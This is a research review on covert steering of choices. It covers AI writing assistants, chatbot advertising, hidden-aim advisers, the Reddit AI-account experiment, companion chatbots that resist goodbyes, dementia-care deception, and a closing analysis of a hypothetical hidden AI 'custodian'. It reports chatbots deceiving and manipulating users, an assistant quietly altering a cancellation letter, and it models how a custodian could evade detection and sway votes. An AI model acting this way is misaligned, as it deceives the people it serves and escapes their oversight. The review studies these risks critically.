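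The failure of the late warning is more surprising, because people could still have corrected their answers. In the Japanese study of defaults, about a fifth of those who had accepted a default changed their minds when the researchers explained it and asked again. Perhaps it is easier to reverse the effect of a default, because a person who learns about a ticked box knows which answer to reconsider. Someone told that her writing assistant was biased would have to work out which of her opinions had come from it.

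In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how writers experience this influence. They had 19 people write with an opinionated assistant, then interviewed each one over a replay of the session. Suggestions appeared when the writer paused for a second or two, often before the writer had thought of anything to say, and writers switched from looking for ideas to judging the one suggested. Most asked only whether they agreed with it. One participant had meant to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted a series of criticisms because "they weren't wrong".

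These writers felt in control because they could reject or delete anything. One told the interviewer, "I have my free will, I hope," while admitting he or she had drifted from a neutral position. They were right that they could veto suggestions, but they had partly given up deciding which ideas to consider. In logs from 1,291 earlier sessions, people wrote more about the topics the assistant raised, even when the text they accepted is excluded. Kong predicted that people who adopt an AI's strong suggestion would feel less like the author of the decision. There is little sign of that in these interviews, though they had no comparison group. A few writers did notice the slant. One called the suggestions "skewed in its agenda" and accepted some anyway, out of curiosity.

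### Advertising inside the answer

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, gave 179 people a chatbot that carried no advertising, worked products into its answers without a label, or worked them in with a "sponsored" label. Between 67% and 88% of the people who received advertising noticed products or brands, but fewer realised that these were advertisements, and some mistook the links for references. With the better of two language models, people rated answers with unlabelled advertising as more credible and helpful than answers without advertising. About half of the people who were shown a label did not notice it.

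Participants' opinions worsened once they learned about the advertising. They called it manipulative and intrusive, and some "actually felt angered and felt tricked". One had asked the chatbot whether anyone was paying it to advertise, and it had said no. Some of these comments were replies to questions about the drawbacks of chatbot advertising, which the researchers also asked people who had seen no ads. The comments therefore mix anger at having been steered with dislike of the idea of chatbot advertising.

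*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book from a real catalogue. The researchers had randomly selected a fifth of the books to promote. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five leading language models. Everyone could then keep the book or take a dollar instead. Afterwards, the researchers revealed which books they were promoting and let participants change that decision.

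| How the system promoted books | Chose a promoted book | Detection score | Fall in share keeping the book after the reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page listing them first | 22.4% | 2.9% | 1.2 points |
| Chatbot showing them first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% | 3.2 points |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | About 5 points |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | 5.0 points |
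| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% | About 5 points |

Chance alone would have produced 20% in the first column. Putting a book first hardly helped, so most of the steering came from what the chatbot wrote. Praising the promoted book seems to have mattered less than playing down the others. The chatbot was most successful when it attached caveats to the other books or described them in a flat sentence or two. This is only a correlation, since the models chose their own tactics.

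The detection score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that really were promoted. Most people scored zero, the score given to anyone who noticed no bias. When the chatbot was openly persuasive, 22% reported some bias, and they usually named the right books. This fell to 15% when the chatbot was told to hide its aim, but it also wrote less one-sidedly and persuaded fewer people. Shalom and colleagues' magician faced the same trade-off between influence and concealment when he let a card show for longer.

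The 35% score in the labelled group probably understates how many people noticed the promotion, because the question measured only whether they thought the chatbot was biased. These people had read a warning and could see labels throughout, so many of those who reported no bias had probably seen the word "Sponsored" and thought of it as ordinary advertising. Salvi and colleagues similarly suspect that people registered the label without connecting it to the chatbot's arguments.

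Labels also made little difference to how people reacted later. After the reveal, the share keeping their book fell by about five points in all three groups that had faced persuasion, whether or not they had read a warning beforehand. Salvi and colleagues call the drop modest, and most people who had first chosen to keep their book did not change their minds. But only 30% to 39% had made that choice, so the drop amounts to about one in seven of them. It also did not depend entirely on persuasion, since people whose chatbot had described every book neutrally reacted too. The result is discouraging for anyone hoping that honesty in advance will prevent resentment. People could learn from a small label that a book had a sponsor, but they learned only at the end that the whole conversation had an aim.

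An assistant can steer without recommending anything. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, simulated a shopping assistant that asked the customer one question and passed the answer to a separate program, which recommended a product without knowing who the sponsor was. When the assistant had instructions to ask about the sponsored product's strong point but not its rival's, the program recommended the sponsored product 30 percentage points more often. A milder commercial instruction had no effect. The customers were also simulated, and there were just 40 cases, so the experiment shows only that the method can work. The method is close to equivoque, where the magician also controls the result through what he asks.

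### Advisers with hidden aims

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people imaginary problems, each with one good solution and three bad ones. Some problems were about money, such as which product to buy, and others were emotional, such as how to handle a conflict. People rated the solutions, discussed them with an AI adviser and rated them again. One adviser was designed to help, a second to secretly push a bad solution, and a third to do the same with a list of psychological tactics, such as flattery and guilt.

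With the emotional problems, people moved to a bad solution in about 42% of cases after talking to either manipulative adviser, compared with 13% after talking to the helpful one. With the money problems, the figures were about 60% for the manipulative advisers and either 28% or 36% for the helpful one (the paper gives both). The list of tactics did not reliably increase these shifts.

Between 76% and 87% of people rated the manipulative advisers as helpful. The researchers did not ask about hidden motives, but some people brought them up. For the money problems, 13% of people with the plain manipulative adviser and 29% of those with the tactical one did so, compared with nobody who had the helpful adviser. For the emotional problems, the figures were 8% and 10%, slightly more than the 3% who suspected the helpful adviser. Since people had to volunteer their suspicions, the true figures are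 probably higher, as they were for the swapped photographs. The plain manipulative adviser, which used no obvious tactics, was just as effective as the tactical one and apparently drew less suspicion.

In all these experiments, people had already set out to choose something or write about it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when the assistant has to find its own opportunity to persuade. They built a general chatbot and had 3,160 American voters spend a month getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, they instructed some voters' chatbots to argue against the voter's opinion of a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever they could do so naturally, at most once in a conversation.

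After five weeks, only a third of these people had come across the subject, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page to bring it up more often. Even so, 40% never came across it. Opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point in a hypothetical vote. At the end, a chatbot openly argued with another group about basic income, and that single conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

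The chatbot's subtlety may partly explain the tiny effect, but a side experiment suggests that its lack of opportunities to steer users mattered more. During the first month, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which secretly took a favourable line with some of them and a balanced one with the rest. The favourable line moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later. Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments overstate the danger to democracy, because few people ask a chatbot about any particular policy. This reassurance does not apply to an AI custodian, because people would have to go to it about jobs, homes and journeys, so it would seldom need to change the subject.

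### Secret accounts on a debating forum

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers who identified themselves as from the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Members didn't learn about the deception for months, whereas researchers who deceive participants in a laboratory usually tell them within the hour. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses the 1,532 comments these accounts left.

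For each post, language models wrote 16 possible replies and another model picked the most promising. In one version of the experiment, the system also guessed the poster's sex, age, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts and tailored the reply to them. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, notes that the researchers reviewed the comments before posting them. The accounts often posed as people with relevant experience. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* lists a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed found a claimed identity in 43% of the comments and an appeal to personal experience in 65%.

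The comments changed some minds. Members award a "delta" to anyone who shifts their opinion, and each account reportedly earned between 6 and 12. These totals don't show how persuasive the accounts were, because they include no comparison with what a human would have earned from as many comments.

The moderators found out because the researchers emailed them in March, after the experiment had ended. In the email, quoted in eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*, the researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but argued that the importance of the subject justified it. The moderators told the members on 26 April 2025. They called the experiment "psychological manipulation", according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*.

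Members and moderators objected to the secret automation, the invented identities and the profiling of people who had not consented. Objecting to persuasion itself would have been strange, since they had joined a forum for having their minds changed. But they had agreed to hear arguments from other people who drew on their own lives. Someone who reconsidered her opinion of rape trials after reading a supposed survivor's account had relied on invented testimony, and she could not correct that by rechecking the argument's logic.

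Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands against the researchers. Its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The draft paper disappeared from public view. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university gave the lead researcher a warning but stood by its approval of the study. Three researchers from the Coalition for Independent Technology Research wrote in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* that there was "no question" the experiment was unethical.

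Members could not undo four months of conversation, so they directed their anger at the people responsible, an indirect form of reactance. It is unclear how many members shared this anger, because the public record comes mostly from moderators, lawyers and users who felt strongly enough to post. Members who had awarded a delta and were not bothered afterwards would not appear in it.

### Companions that resist a goodbye

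Companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend or partner, steer people when they try to leave. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) cites research showing that emotional appeals when users say goodbye can keep them talking longer. Yang also collected 118 public reports of assistants and companions that used past conversations or a supposed relationship in handling what a user wanted. Some companions begged users not to delete them and brought up shared experiences. When users wrote that their character was leaving, some role-playing systems wrote the next scene so that the character stayed or came back. Yang searched for such cases, so the collection cannot show how common they are.

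A user can see a system's plea not to go, but she may not know the reason for it. The plea could come from the system's picture of the relationship or from a company that profits when people stay, and Yang allows for both. The role-playing cases are different because the user has already said she is leaving, and the system overrides her decision by continuing the story.

Yang tested an everyday version of this with 360 people, who told an assistant to write a letter cancelling an arrangement. One assistant openly resisted, and fewer people finished the task, but the letters they sent followed the instruction. Another assistant wrote a letter that asked only for a suspension. Nearly as many people as usual sent a letter, and 75% sent the suspension request. Eleven of those who sent it still said at the end that they wanted to cancel.

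Those 11 people resemble the participants in choice blindness experiments who accepted the face they had rejected. The others are harder to interpret, because some may have decided that a suspension was a good idea and some may have agreed to it only because the letter was already there. A company that counted completed tasks would see almost no difference between this assistant and an obedient one.

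### Telling a computer what to do

Sending someone else's letter is an extreme case of a common situation, in which a person gives an instruction and a computer carries it out. In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) studied how much of the result still feels like the person's own. In two experiments, people pressed a key, the computer responded and an outcome followed. The researchers measured the immediate feeling of agency through intentional binding (how close together in time an action and its effect seem). People showed this feeling for the computer's response but not for the final outcome. But when the researchers also asked them directly in the second experiment, people judged that they had caused the outcome, as long as it was meaningful and their instruction was specific.

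A person may feel detached from what her assistant has done and still, on reflection, hold herself responsible for it. If people judge authorship by remembering that they gave a precise instruction, they may claim a result that departed from it, which would benefit anyone who altered the work in between.

Delegation can take away the action, the decision or both. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, tested some of these cases separately in a game in which 43 students inflated balloons on a screen. Students chose which key to press and when, chose only when, pressed a given key on cue, or watched the computer start by itself. They felt less in control the more the computer took over. Chen and Zhang also cite an experiment by Zanatto and colleagues in which people felt less agency when a machine determined what to do or whether to do it, but not when it determined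 only the timing. In the balloon game, though, the choice of key was trivial, since students had no reason to prefer one key to another.

A small study of household robots comes closer to decisions that people care about. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) described four robots to 21 people, mostly young women, and asked how much agency they would feel with each. The user drove the first robot by remote control and taught the second, which then worked alone. A hired operator drove the third, and the fourth followed its manufacturer's program. On a five-point scale, expected agency fell by 0.9 points when the robot acted alone and by 2.0 when a third party was in charge. People expected to feel much more agency with the robot they had taught than with the one the hired operator drove, although they would drive neither.

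If that holds outside a questionnaire, people lose little by giving up the action as long as they keep the decision. But these people knew who was in charge, and they were predicting how they would feel. People tend to expect nudges to feel worse than they do. Bhat's writers, by contrast, pressed every key themselves while an assistant supplied many of the ideas, and they felt in control. A person can lose part of a decision without seeing anything change, which makes that loss harder to notice than a robot taking over the action.

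### How noticing compares with cards and defaults

| What steered people | How many noticed | What counted as noticing |
|---|---|---|
| Equivoque with four cards | None of 97 | Working out the trick |
| Criss-Cross Force | 2 of 30 | Realising that the cut had not mattered |
| Undisclosed defaults | About a third to 85% | Seeing that an option was preselected |
| Opinionated writing assistant | 10% to 30% | Denying that its suggestions were balanced |
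| Shopping chatbot, openly persuasive | 22% | Reporting bias when asked |
| Shopping chatbot, hiding its aim | 15% | Reporting bias when asked |
| Adviser with a hidden aim | 8% to 29% | Mentioning a hidden motive unprompted |

People noticed the AI systems more often than the card tricks and less often than most defaults, but the last column makes a strict ranking impossible. A magician's audience knows there is a trick but fails to explain it, and explaining a trick is much harder than suspecting bias. A default is visible on the screen, so noticing it takes only attention. Detection is also poor outside AI. *Paid to Look Like Truth* (2026) cites a study of 800 adults in which 9% recognised native advertising, which is made to look like the articles around it.

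An adaptive system does change how a person could find out that she is being steered. To see that an assistant is biased, she has to know what a fair one would have written, including which caveats it would have left out and what question it would have asked instead. Researchers can learn this from a control group, but she has only one conversation. If a crossing button does nothing, she can ask her neighbours about it, and one reporter can expose it for the whole city. But if an assistant writes something different for each neighbour, their accounts will differ even when nothing is wrong.

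An adaptive system can also be designed to avoid suspicion. Velez and colleagues used a second language model to check the chatbot's remarks about basic income. If it rated a closing paragraph as forced, their software deleted the paragraph before the user saw it. A magician has no such filter, and Pailhès and colleagues' spectators felt a little less free each time the magician repeated equivoque. Shalom's participants differed in how well they sensed the magician's influence, but all of them saw the card for the same fixed lengths of time. A system that learned how much steering each person would tolerate could steer less observant people harder and others more gently. None of these experiments tested this kind of adjustment, and the longest lasted eight weeks.

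## Managed choice and benevolent deception in dementia and nursing care

Dementia care is the closest existing case to an AI custodian. Unlike an experiment, a nursing home may arrange a person's choices for the rest of her life. Residents with dementia often cannot leave, and the staff who decide what they may do mostly mean well. Some homes have built shops, streets and even bus stops so that residents can lead something like an ordinary life inside a fence. Some residents notice the fence, and there is little good evidence on whether living this way makes residents better off.

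### Villages with a locked gate

De Hogeweyk, which opened in the Dutch town of Weesp in 2009, was the first *dementia village*. *Innovation Pathways for Age-Friendly Homes in Europe* describes a gated neighbourhood with a general store, a restaurant and a theatre, where 169 residents live in houses of six or seven people. Staff wear ordinary clothes, and each house has a style, such as "urban" or "traditional", to suit its residents. *Best Practices from Eight European Dementia-Friendly Study Cases of Innovation* adds that the usual services of a care home operate behind this everyday design. *Fake bus stops for persons with dementia?* (Lorey, 2019) reports that the village has only one main exit, which is easy to overlook.

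Most choices in such a village are real. A resident can go to the shop or sit in the garden instead. The managers have removed one option, which is to leave the village, and have tried to make its absence hard to notice.

For *Navigating new pathways* (2026), Lillekroken, Hessevaagbakke and colleagues interviewed 53 staff at two Norwegian villages with fenced gardens and wristbands that track residents. Staff thought residents benefited from being free to walk about. Residents who had come from ordinary nursing homes at first asked whether they were allowed outside, and only gradually felt safe going out. But one woman became upset whenever she reached the locked door at reception. She told staff, "This is a prison," and when they answered that she could go wherever she liked, she replied, "But I can't get out."

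Her carers were describing the choices she had, but not the one she said she lacked. The researchers did not interview residents, so nobody knows how many others felt as she did. Another employee asked why one door had no sign and learned that the managers did not want to guide residents through it. If reactance theory is right, a missing sign should provoke less protest than a locked door.

People can also overlook options that their carers want them to use. Readman, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of the UK's First Day Center Dementia Village*, interviewed 11 staff and 11 clients at a day centre with a replica street. One client liked being able to wander out to it at any time. Another had been waiting for someone to take them, unaware that they could simply go.

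### What the villages achieve

Lillekroken and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that no study had investigated whether dementia villages improve residents' behaviour, abilities, cognition or quality of life. The fullest data come from the Village Landais Alzheimer, which opened in south-western France in 2020. The Département des Landes, the local authority that helps to fund the village, reported in a 2023 press pack (*Premiers enseignements scientifiques et pratiques 3 ans après l'ouverture*) that residents' practical abilities declined as expected in the year after they arrived, while their scores for cognition, anxiety, depression and quality of life stayed stable.

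The press pack contrasts this with published studies in which people got worse after entering ordinary homes. But those studies covered different people in different places, and a comparison with 11 nearby nursing homes was still under way. Averages can also look stable if the residents who decline fastest die or become too ill to test. Hélène Amieva, who leads the research, told the BBC's *Landais Alzheimer* that the village seemed to be influencing the course of the disease, but the comparison with other homes would be needed to establish that.

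*Healthcare Utilization Among Older Adults With Dementia in France* (2026) compared hospital use by the village's residents with that of similar nursing-home residents in a national insurance database. In an average quarter, 6.4% of the villagers went into hospital, compared with 11.1% of the nursing-home residents. The villagers' stays were shorter (10.5 days against 15.2), and fewer died in hospital (9% against 31%). The researchers weighted the data to make the groups alike but warn that clinical differences may remain. Staffing could also matter. The Département des Landes' *Rencontre internationale du Village Landais Alzheimer* (2025) lists the equivalent of 131.5 full-time staff for 120 places, and this level of staffing might keep people out of hospital even in a building without shops or streets.

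Studies of smaller homelike units give mixed results. *Assessment of innovative living and care arrangements for persons with dementia*, a systematic review, describes one study in which both nurses and relatives thought that residents of small homes had more to do than residents of ordinary wards, but only the relatives thought the residents felt more at home. The relatives may have known the residents better, or the pleasant surroundings may have reassured the relatives themselves.

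None of these outcomes measures whether residents feel free. When a BBC reporter asked a couple in the French village if they were happy, the husband said, "Yes we are - truly." There is no reason to doubt him, but people can be happy somewhere without having thought about whether they could leave.

### Buses that never come

Some German nursing homes have gone further and put up imitation bus stops. Lorey describes shelters with benches, timetables and the green "H" of a German bus stop, placed in corridors and gardens. A resident who wants to go home sits down to wait, and staff can watch her there instead of searching the streets. She does choose to wait, but no bus will come, so her choice is illusory in a way that a trip to the village shop is not.

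Lorey found no studies of the benefits or risks of these bus stops. Carers report that residents sitting at them become less agitated, but a seat, some company and a nurse's attention might calm people just as well without the pretence of a bus. Lorey suggests a less convincing version, with sofas, bookshelves and films of landscapes, which visitors could enjoy too. If a comparison showed that residents settled as readily in this version, homes would have no good reason to deceive them.

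In Lorey's view, the bus shelter is a deception from the start, but it becomes a lie when someone tells the resident that the bus will be there in a few minutes. The Mental Health Foundation's *What is Truth?* (2016), the report of a British inquiry, recommended starting as near to the whole truth as possible and moving toward an untruth only if the truth causes unnecessary distress. By that standard, a carer might first ask the waiting woman about the home she wants to return to.

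### How often carers lie

Lying is common in dementia care. *Key Dimensions of Therapeutic Lies in Dementia Care* cites a 2006 study by the psychologist Ian James and others in which 96% of care staff admitted lying. In *Therapeutic lying in dementia care* (2013), a much smaller survey, 20 respondents (69%) said they had lied to someone who lacked mental capacity when it seemed in that person's interests. Most of the Brazilian speech therapists who answered the survey in *Therapeutic lying* had done so too. Their reasons included calming people, getting them to eat and stopping them from leaving the building.

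Murray, Thompson and colleagues (2024), in *An ethnographic study to develop a taxonomy of lies*, recorded lies as they happened, because people who report their own lies may remember the kind ones best. The lead researcher worked as a nurse on two English hospital wards for people with moderate to severe dementia, and in 338 hours noted 250 lies by 63 staff. The study defined lies broadly, counting anything short of the whole truth, even calling a patient "pet". Staff knew that she was recording them, which may have changed what they said.

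Some of the lies comforted people. When a patient kept asking for their mother, a healthcare assistant answered confidently that the mother was at home and fine. The patient checked once, seemed satisfied and did not ask again. Other lies mainly served the staff. A nurse who wanted to finish her medicine round told a woman reluctant to take her painkillers that her daughter had rung to say she must. The woman let the nurse put the tablets in her mouth but later spat them out.

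Murray and colleagues concluded that patients responded more to the teller's manner and motive than to the content of a lie. The examples fit this conclusion, but the researchers judged motives partly from tone of voice, and a warm tone can soothe someone whatever the words. The study did not compare these carers with equally warm carers who told the truth.

### What people with dementia accept

In *Do people with dementia find lies and deception in dementia care acceptable?*, Day, James and colleagues (2011) found that people with dementia can accept lies told in a person's best interest. Their judgement depended partly on whether the person knew about the lie and on why the carer told it.

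In *To Lie or Not to Lie*, an Irish study by Casey, Lynch and colleagues (2020), focus groups with 14 people with memory problems and 18 unpaid carers drew a similar line. All of them rejected lies meant to deceive, but some would accept a "good lie" or "white lie". According to *Telling a good or white lie*, a fuller account of the study, the teller had to know the person well, feel for them and lie only to relieve their distress. The Institute of Public Health's *Should I Lie* reports that a few participants considered lying "never acceptable", and that people with dementia wanted carers above all to treat them as equal human beings.

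The nurse with the painkillers would have failed this test, and the assistant who spoke of the mother would probably have passed. A fake bus stop is harder to judge because it deceives everyone who sits there, whether or not they are distressed or known to the staff on duty.

These participants could follow a discussion about lying, so most were probably less impaired than the patients on Murray's wards. They were in effect predicting how they would want to be treated later. People are poor at predicting their reactions to nudges, and they may be no better at predicting what they will want in later dementia. But for someone who will lose the ability to judge, an opinion given beforehand may be the closest thing to consent available.

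### When residents see through it

Researchers have barely studied what happens when a person with dementia discovers a deception. Lorey argues, without measurements, that it could cause distress and damage trust in carers. The existing observations are brief. At the British day centre, a member of staff said that a few clients took the replica cake shop for a real one, asked for a cake and became confused or upset when told that it was only there to prompt memories. This happened "very rarely", and the display was not meant to deceive anyone. On one of Murray's wards, two nurses urged an agitated man to take his tablets, and one claimed to have taken hers. He looked at the pot, asked, "What? All of them?" and took none.

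Such cases are weak evidence about people without dementia, mainly because dementia impairs memory. The woman who spat out her painkillers had forgotten the conversation within minutes. Lorey points out that a person can catch a lie only if she knows the facts it contradicts, including where she is and what year it is, and dementia gradually removes that knowledge. Healthy people build up evidence, as they did in the experiments with swapped photographs, but a resident who forgets the last lie has no reason to suspect the next one because of it.

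However, forgetting does not always protect a resident. The Norwegian woman became upset each time she reached the locked door. A resident who forgets that she cannot leave may have to discover this repeatedly, without the chance to get used to it.

Carers also face outside checks. Guidelines by James and others, in FutureLearn's *Guidelines on therapeutic lying*, require staff to assess the person's mental capacity before lying, involve the family, and set out in the care plan how they will handle matters like medication. Practice can be looser. Staff on Murray's wards had planned none of the blatant lies, which were the largest category. But relatives and inspectors have intact memories and live outside the home, so they can compare it with others, complain, and sometimes move a resident elsewhere. If an AI custodian managed everyone's choices, there might be nobody outside its control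 who could check on it in this way.

### A plant and a visitor

Two experiments from the 1970s tested whether small choices improve life in a nursing home. Langer and Rodin (1976), in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged*, suspected that old people in institutions deteriorate partly because they have almost nothing to decide. In a home in Connecticut, the administrator told residents of one floor that they were responsible for themselves and could arrange their rooms, decide how to spend their time and complain about what they disliked. They could also choose a plant to look after and a night to see a film. On another floor, he stressed that the staff were responsible for residents' happiness. Those residents received a plant that the nurses watered, and staff told them which night they would see the film.

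Residents on both floors already had many of the freedoms he listed, so the experiment mostly changed what they believed was up to them. After three weeks, those who had heard the message about responsibility were more alert and active and reported greater wellbeing. Their choices were modest but genuine, unlike the false control in the shock and noise experiments.

The study's statistical evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. Save My Exams' *AP Psychology Article Analysis Question 2026* (2026) gives the groups as 47 and 44 people, but World Database of Happiness' *Correlational findings* notes that the researchers assigned whole floors rather than individuals. With one floor in each condition, a kinder nurse or an outbreak of flu on either floor could have produced the difference. Only 45 residents answered the question about happiness. Eighteen months later, 15% of the responsibility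 group had died, compared with 30% of the others. Rodin and Langer first reported this gap as highly significant, then published a correction in which it fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

A later experiment, *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence*, gave 14 residents both a similar message and real opportunities to exercise control. They felt more competent and thought better of themselves than 14 other residents did. Because they received both, the experiment cannot show which helped.

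In a 1976 experiment by the psychologist Richard Schulz, students visited people in a retirement home for about two months. Ten residents decided when the visits took place and how long they lasted, ten had no say but knew the schedule in advance, ten received visits without warning, and ten had no visitors. The residents who controlled their visits ended up healthier and more content than those with surprise visits or none, but so did the residents who only knew the schedule. With ten people in each group, a modest advantage of control could easily have gone undetected. Still, predictability may provide much of the benefit that people attribute to choice.

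Schulz and Barbara Hanusa checked on the residents two to three and a half years after the visits ended. They reported in 1978 that the two groups that had benefited had declined sharply in health and enthusiasm for life, while the other two had stayed about the same. With so few people, a handful of illnesses could account for much of this. Schulz and Hanusa also considered why Langer and Rodin's residents had apparently fared better over time. Those residents had been told that they were capable of running their own lives, and could go on believing it after the researchers left. Schulz's residents had control only over a student's visits, and had no say in the visits ending.

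## Whether an AI custodian could meet the need for autonomy with managed choices

People living under an AI custodian would be in much the same position as Schulz's residents, but for life. They would have a say in many things, but not in the limits the custodian set. Whether they would still feel free probably depends on how much it told them. A hidden custodian would have to deceive people for far longer than researchers have ever tried to. The evidence for an open one is better, but nearly all of it comes from people who could refuse. Getting people's agreement beforehand fits self-determination theory best, provided they can withdraw it.

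### Three designs

Imagine a woman who wants to sail alone across an ocean, which the custodian considers too dangerous.

A hidden custodian, like the Protector God on the Future of Life Institute's list, would not tell her so. Her boat would turn out to need repairs, a storm forecast would delay her, and an old friend would invite her somewhere else that month. She would give up the trip and believe she had changed her own mind.

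An open custodian would tell her that she may sail only within reach of a rescue boat, and explain why. Within that limit, her choices would have real consequences. She could lose a race or wreck a boat that took her years to build.

The third custodian would enforce the same limit, but only because she and everyone else had agreed to it beforehand, perhaps in a vote.

How much a custodian forbids is separate from how openly it forbids it. The same list includes a "Gatekeeper", an AI that interferes only as much as needed to stop anyone from building another superintelligence. A sailor would rarely run into its limits, but technological progress would stall permanently.

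### How long a hidden custodian could stay hidden

The argument for hiding the management is that people who don't notice it keep their sense of autonomy and don't resent it. None of the 97 people steered by equivoque in the cafeteria worked it out, and many participants in choice blindness experiments explained choices they had never made. An AI custodian would know its wards far better than a magician knows a spectator. It could also arrange for most of their efforts to succeed, which seems to make people feel more in control.

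But small chances of noticing add up. Suppose that a person has a 0.001 chance of noticing each managed choice and faces five of them a day, or 1,825 a year. Her chance of missing any one of them is 0.999, so her chance of missing them all is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,825 times. The chance that she notices at least one within a year is

1 − 0.999^1825 ≈ 0.84,

or about 84%. She is more likely than not to have noticed something after 139 days. To keep her chance of ever noticing below 1% over 70 years, the custodian would have to reduce the risk for each choice to about one in 13 million.

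The figure of 0.001 is an assumption, and the experiments cannot show that any trick is detected that rarely. When none of 97 people detects equivoque, the true detection rate could be as high as 3%. Researchers would need to test about 3,000 people without a single detection to be reasonably confident that the rate was below 0.001.

The formula also assumes that the chance of noticing is the same for every choice and doesn't depend on earlier choices. Neither assumption is realistic. Suspicion probably builds, as it did with the swapped photographs, but some people are much more observant than others. If half the population had a 0.002 chance each time and the other half never noticed anything, the average would still be 0.001, but only 49% of people would notice something within a year.

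People who compare notes have a better chance, because one person's discovery can inform the rest. With the same assumptions, the figures for 30 days are:

| Who compares notes | Managed choices | Chance that someone notices at least one |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 150 | 14% |
| Ten friends | 1,500 | 78% |
| A village of 100 | 15,000 | Over 99.9% |

The table counts only what each person could have noticed alone, but friends who compare their experiences may also find things that none of them could have seen separately. Two spectators who touched the same card in equivoque might realise that the magician had kept it for one and discarded it for the other. A custodian could make such comparisons less useful by treating everybody differently, as AI assistants already do.

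An AI custodian could also learn from near-discoveries. If it dropped a method after a puzzled look or a repeated question, the risk of discovery would fall over time. Suppose the chance of noticing each choice starts at 0.001 and halves every month. The risk is then 26% in the first year and hardly grows afterwards, however long the person lives. Slower learning reduces the risk much less. If the chance falls to half its original value in the second month, a third in the third month and so on, the risk is 38% in the first year and reaches 67% over 70 years. Nobody knows which pattern is more realistic, and a custodian would have to avoid discovery in its first months, when it had learned least.

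A person can notice something odd without exposing the custodian. Many people who saw the wrong photograph blamed themselves, and some said nothing. A custodian that could talk every doubter out of their suspicions might keep operating after thousands of discoveries, but it would then be managing what people believed about their own lives as well as what they chose.

### What a nudge leaves open

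An open custodian avoids this risk because it doesn't hide its steering. In the appliance experiment, people who had read and understood a notice about the default still followed the default and felt no less autonomous. An open custodian could also give reasons for a limit and leave some room for choice, which can make the limit feel less controlling.

Everyone in the trials of disclosed nudges could refuse. People who read a notice about a default learned that somebody wanted them to keep it, but could see that they did not have to. An open custodian would also tell people what it wanted, but they would have no way to refuse. The trials therefore cannot show how much of people's calm came from the honesty of the notice and how much from being able to refuse.

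An experiment could separate the effect of learning about the steering from the effect of being able to refuse it. Some people would learn of the steering and others would not, and only half of each group would be able to refuse. The experiment would still have to restrict only small freedoms and restore them at the end, while people under an AI custodian could lose large freedoms permanently.

Removing the way out may not make people angrier, since Laurin and colleagues found that people come to accept restrictions they see as certain. In the speed-limit study of 76 students, this happened mainly among those who drove often. Students who seldom drove neither approved of the lower limits nor rebelled against them.

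Their other study asked 258 Americans about a ban on using a phone at the wheel. People who read that the ban was certain cared less about phoning while driving. Those who read that officials would very probably approve it cared more. When the same ban applied to India, neither effect appeared.

On this evidence, people under a custodian that was open about its control could stay angrier if one appeal in a thousand succeeded than if they could not appeal at all. However, the participants had only read about restrictions for a few minutes. Laurin and colleagues suspect that people would not rationalise a restriction that was too sudden or abhorrent, such as the government arranging all marriages. They also suggest that citizens may turn against a regime once they see similar ones fall. Under a worldwide custodian, people would have no similar regime to watch, but they could still read about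 life before it took over.

### Agreeing to the limits first

Prior agreement could supply the endorsement that autonomy requires under self-determination theory. A sailor who voted for the rescue limit because she did not want volunteers to drown looking for her might feel quite free when it stopped her.

But she may change her mind. People are poor at predicting how they will feel about being steered, and a rule that seemed sensible to her at 30 may seem unbearable at 50. People born later would have had no part in the agreement. Regular votes would help, but only if a majority could actually dismiss the custodian.

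*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) finds the same weakness in fiduciary theory, which treats a ruler as a trustee who must act for the people. The paper considers this the most promising framework for limited AI rule. But trusteeship works in practice only if people can oversee the trustee and revoke its power, and they may be unable to do either when the trustee is vastly more capable than they are.

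A custodian might also influence the vote, as Salvi and colleagues' chatbot influenced people's choice of book. Choosing a government differs from choosing a book, but a custodian that answered everybody's questions about the vote would have many chances to influence it. Agreement would mean little unless people could get information and organise themselves without the custodian's help.

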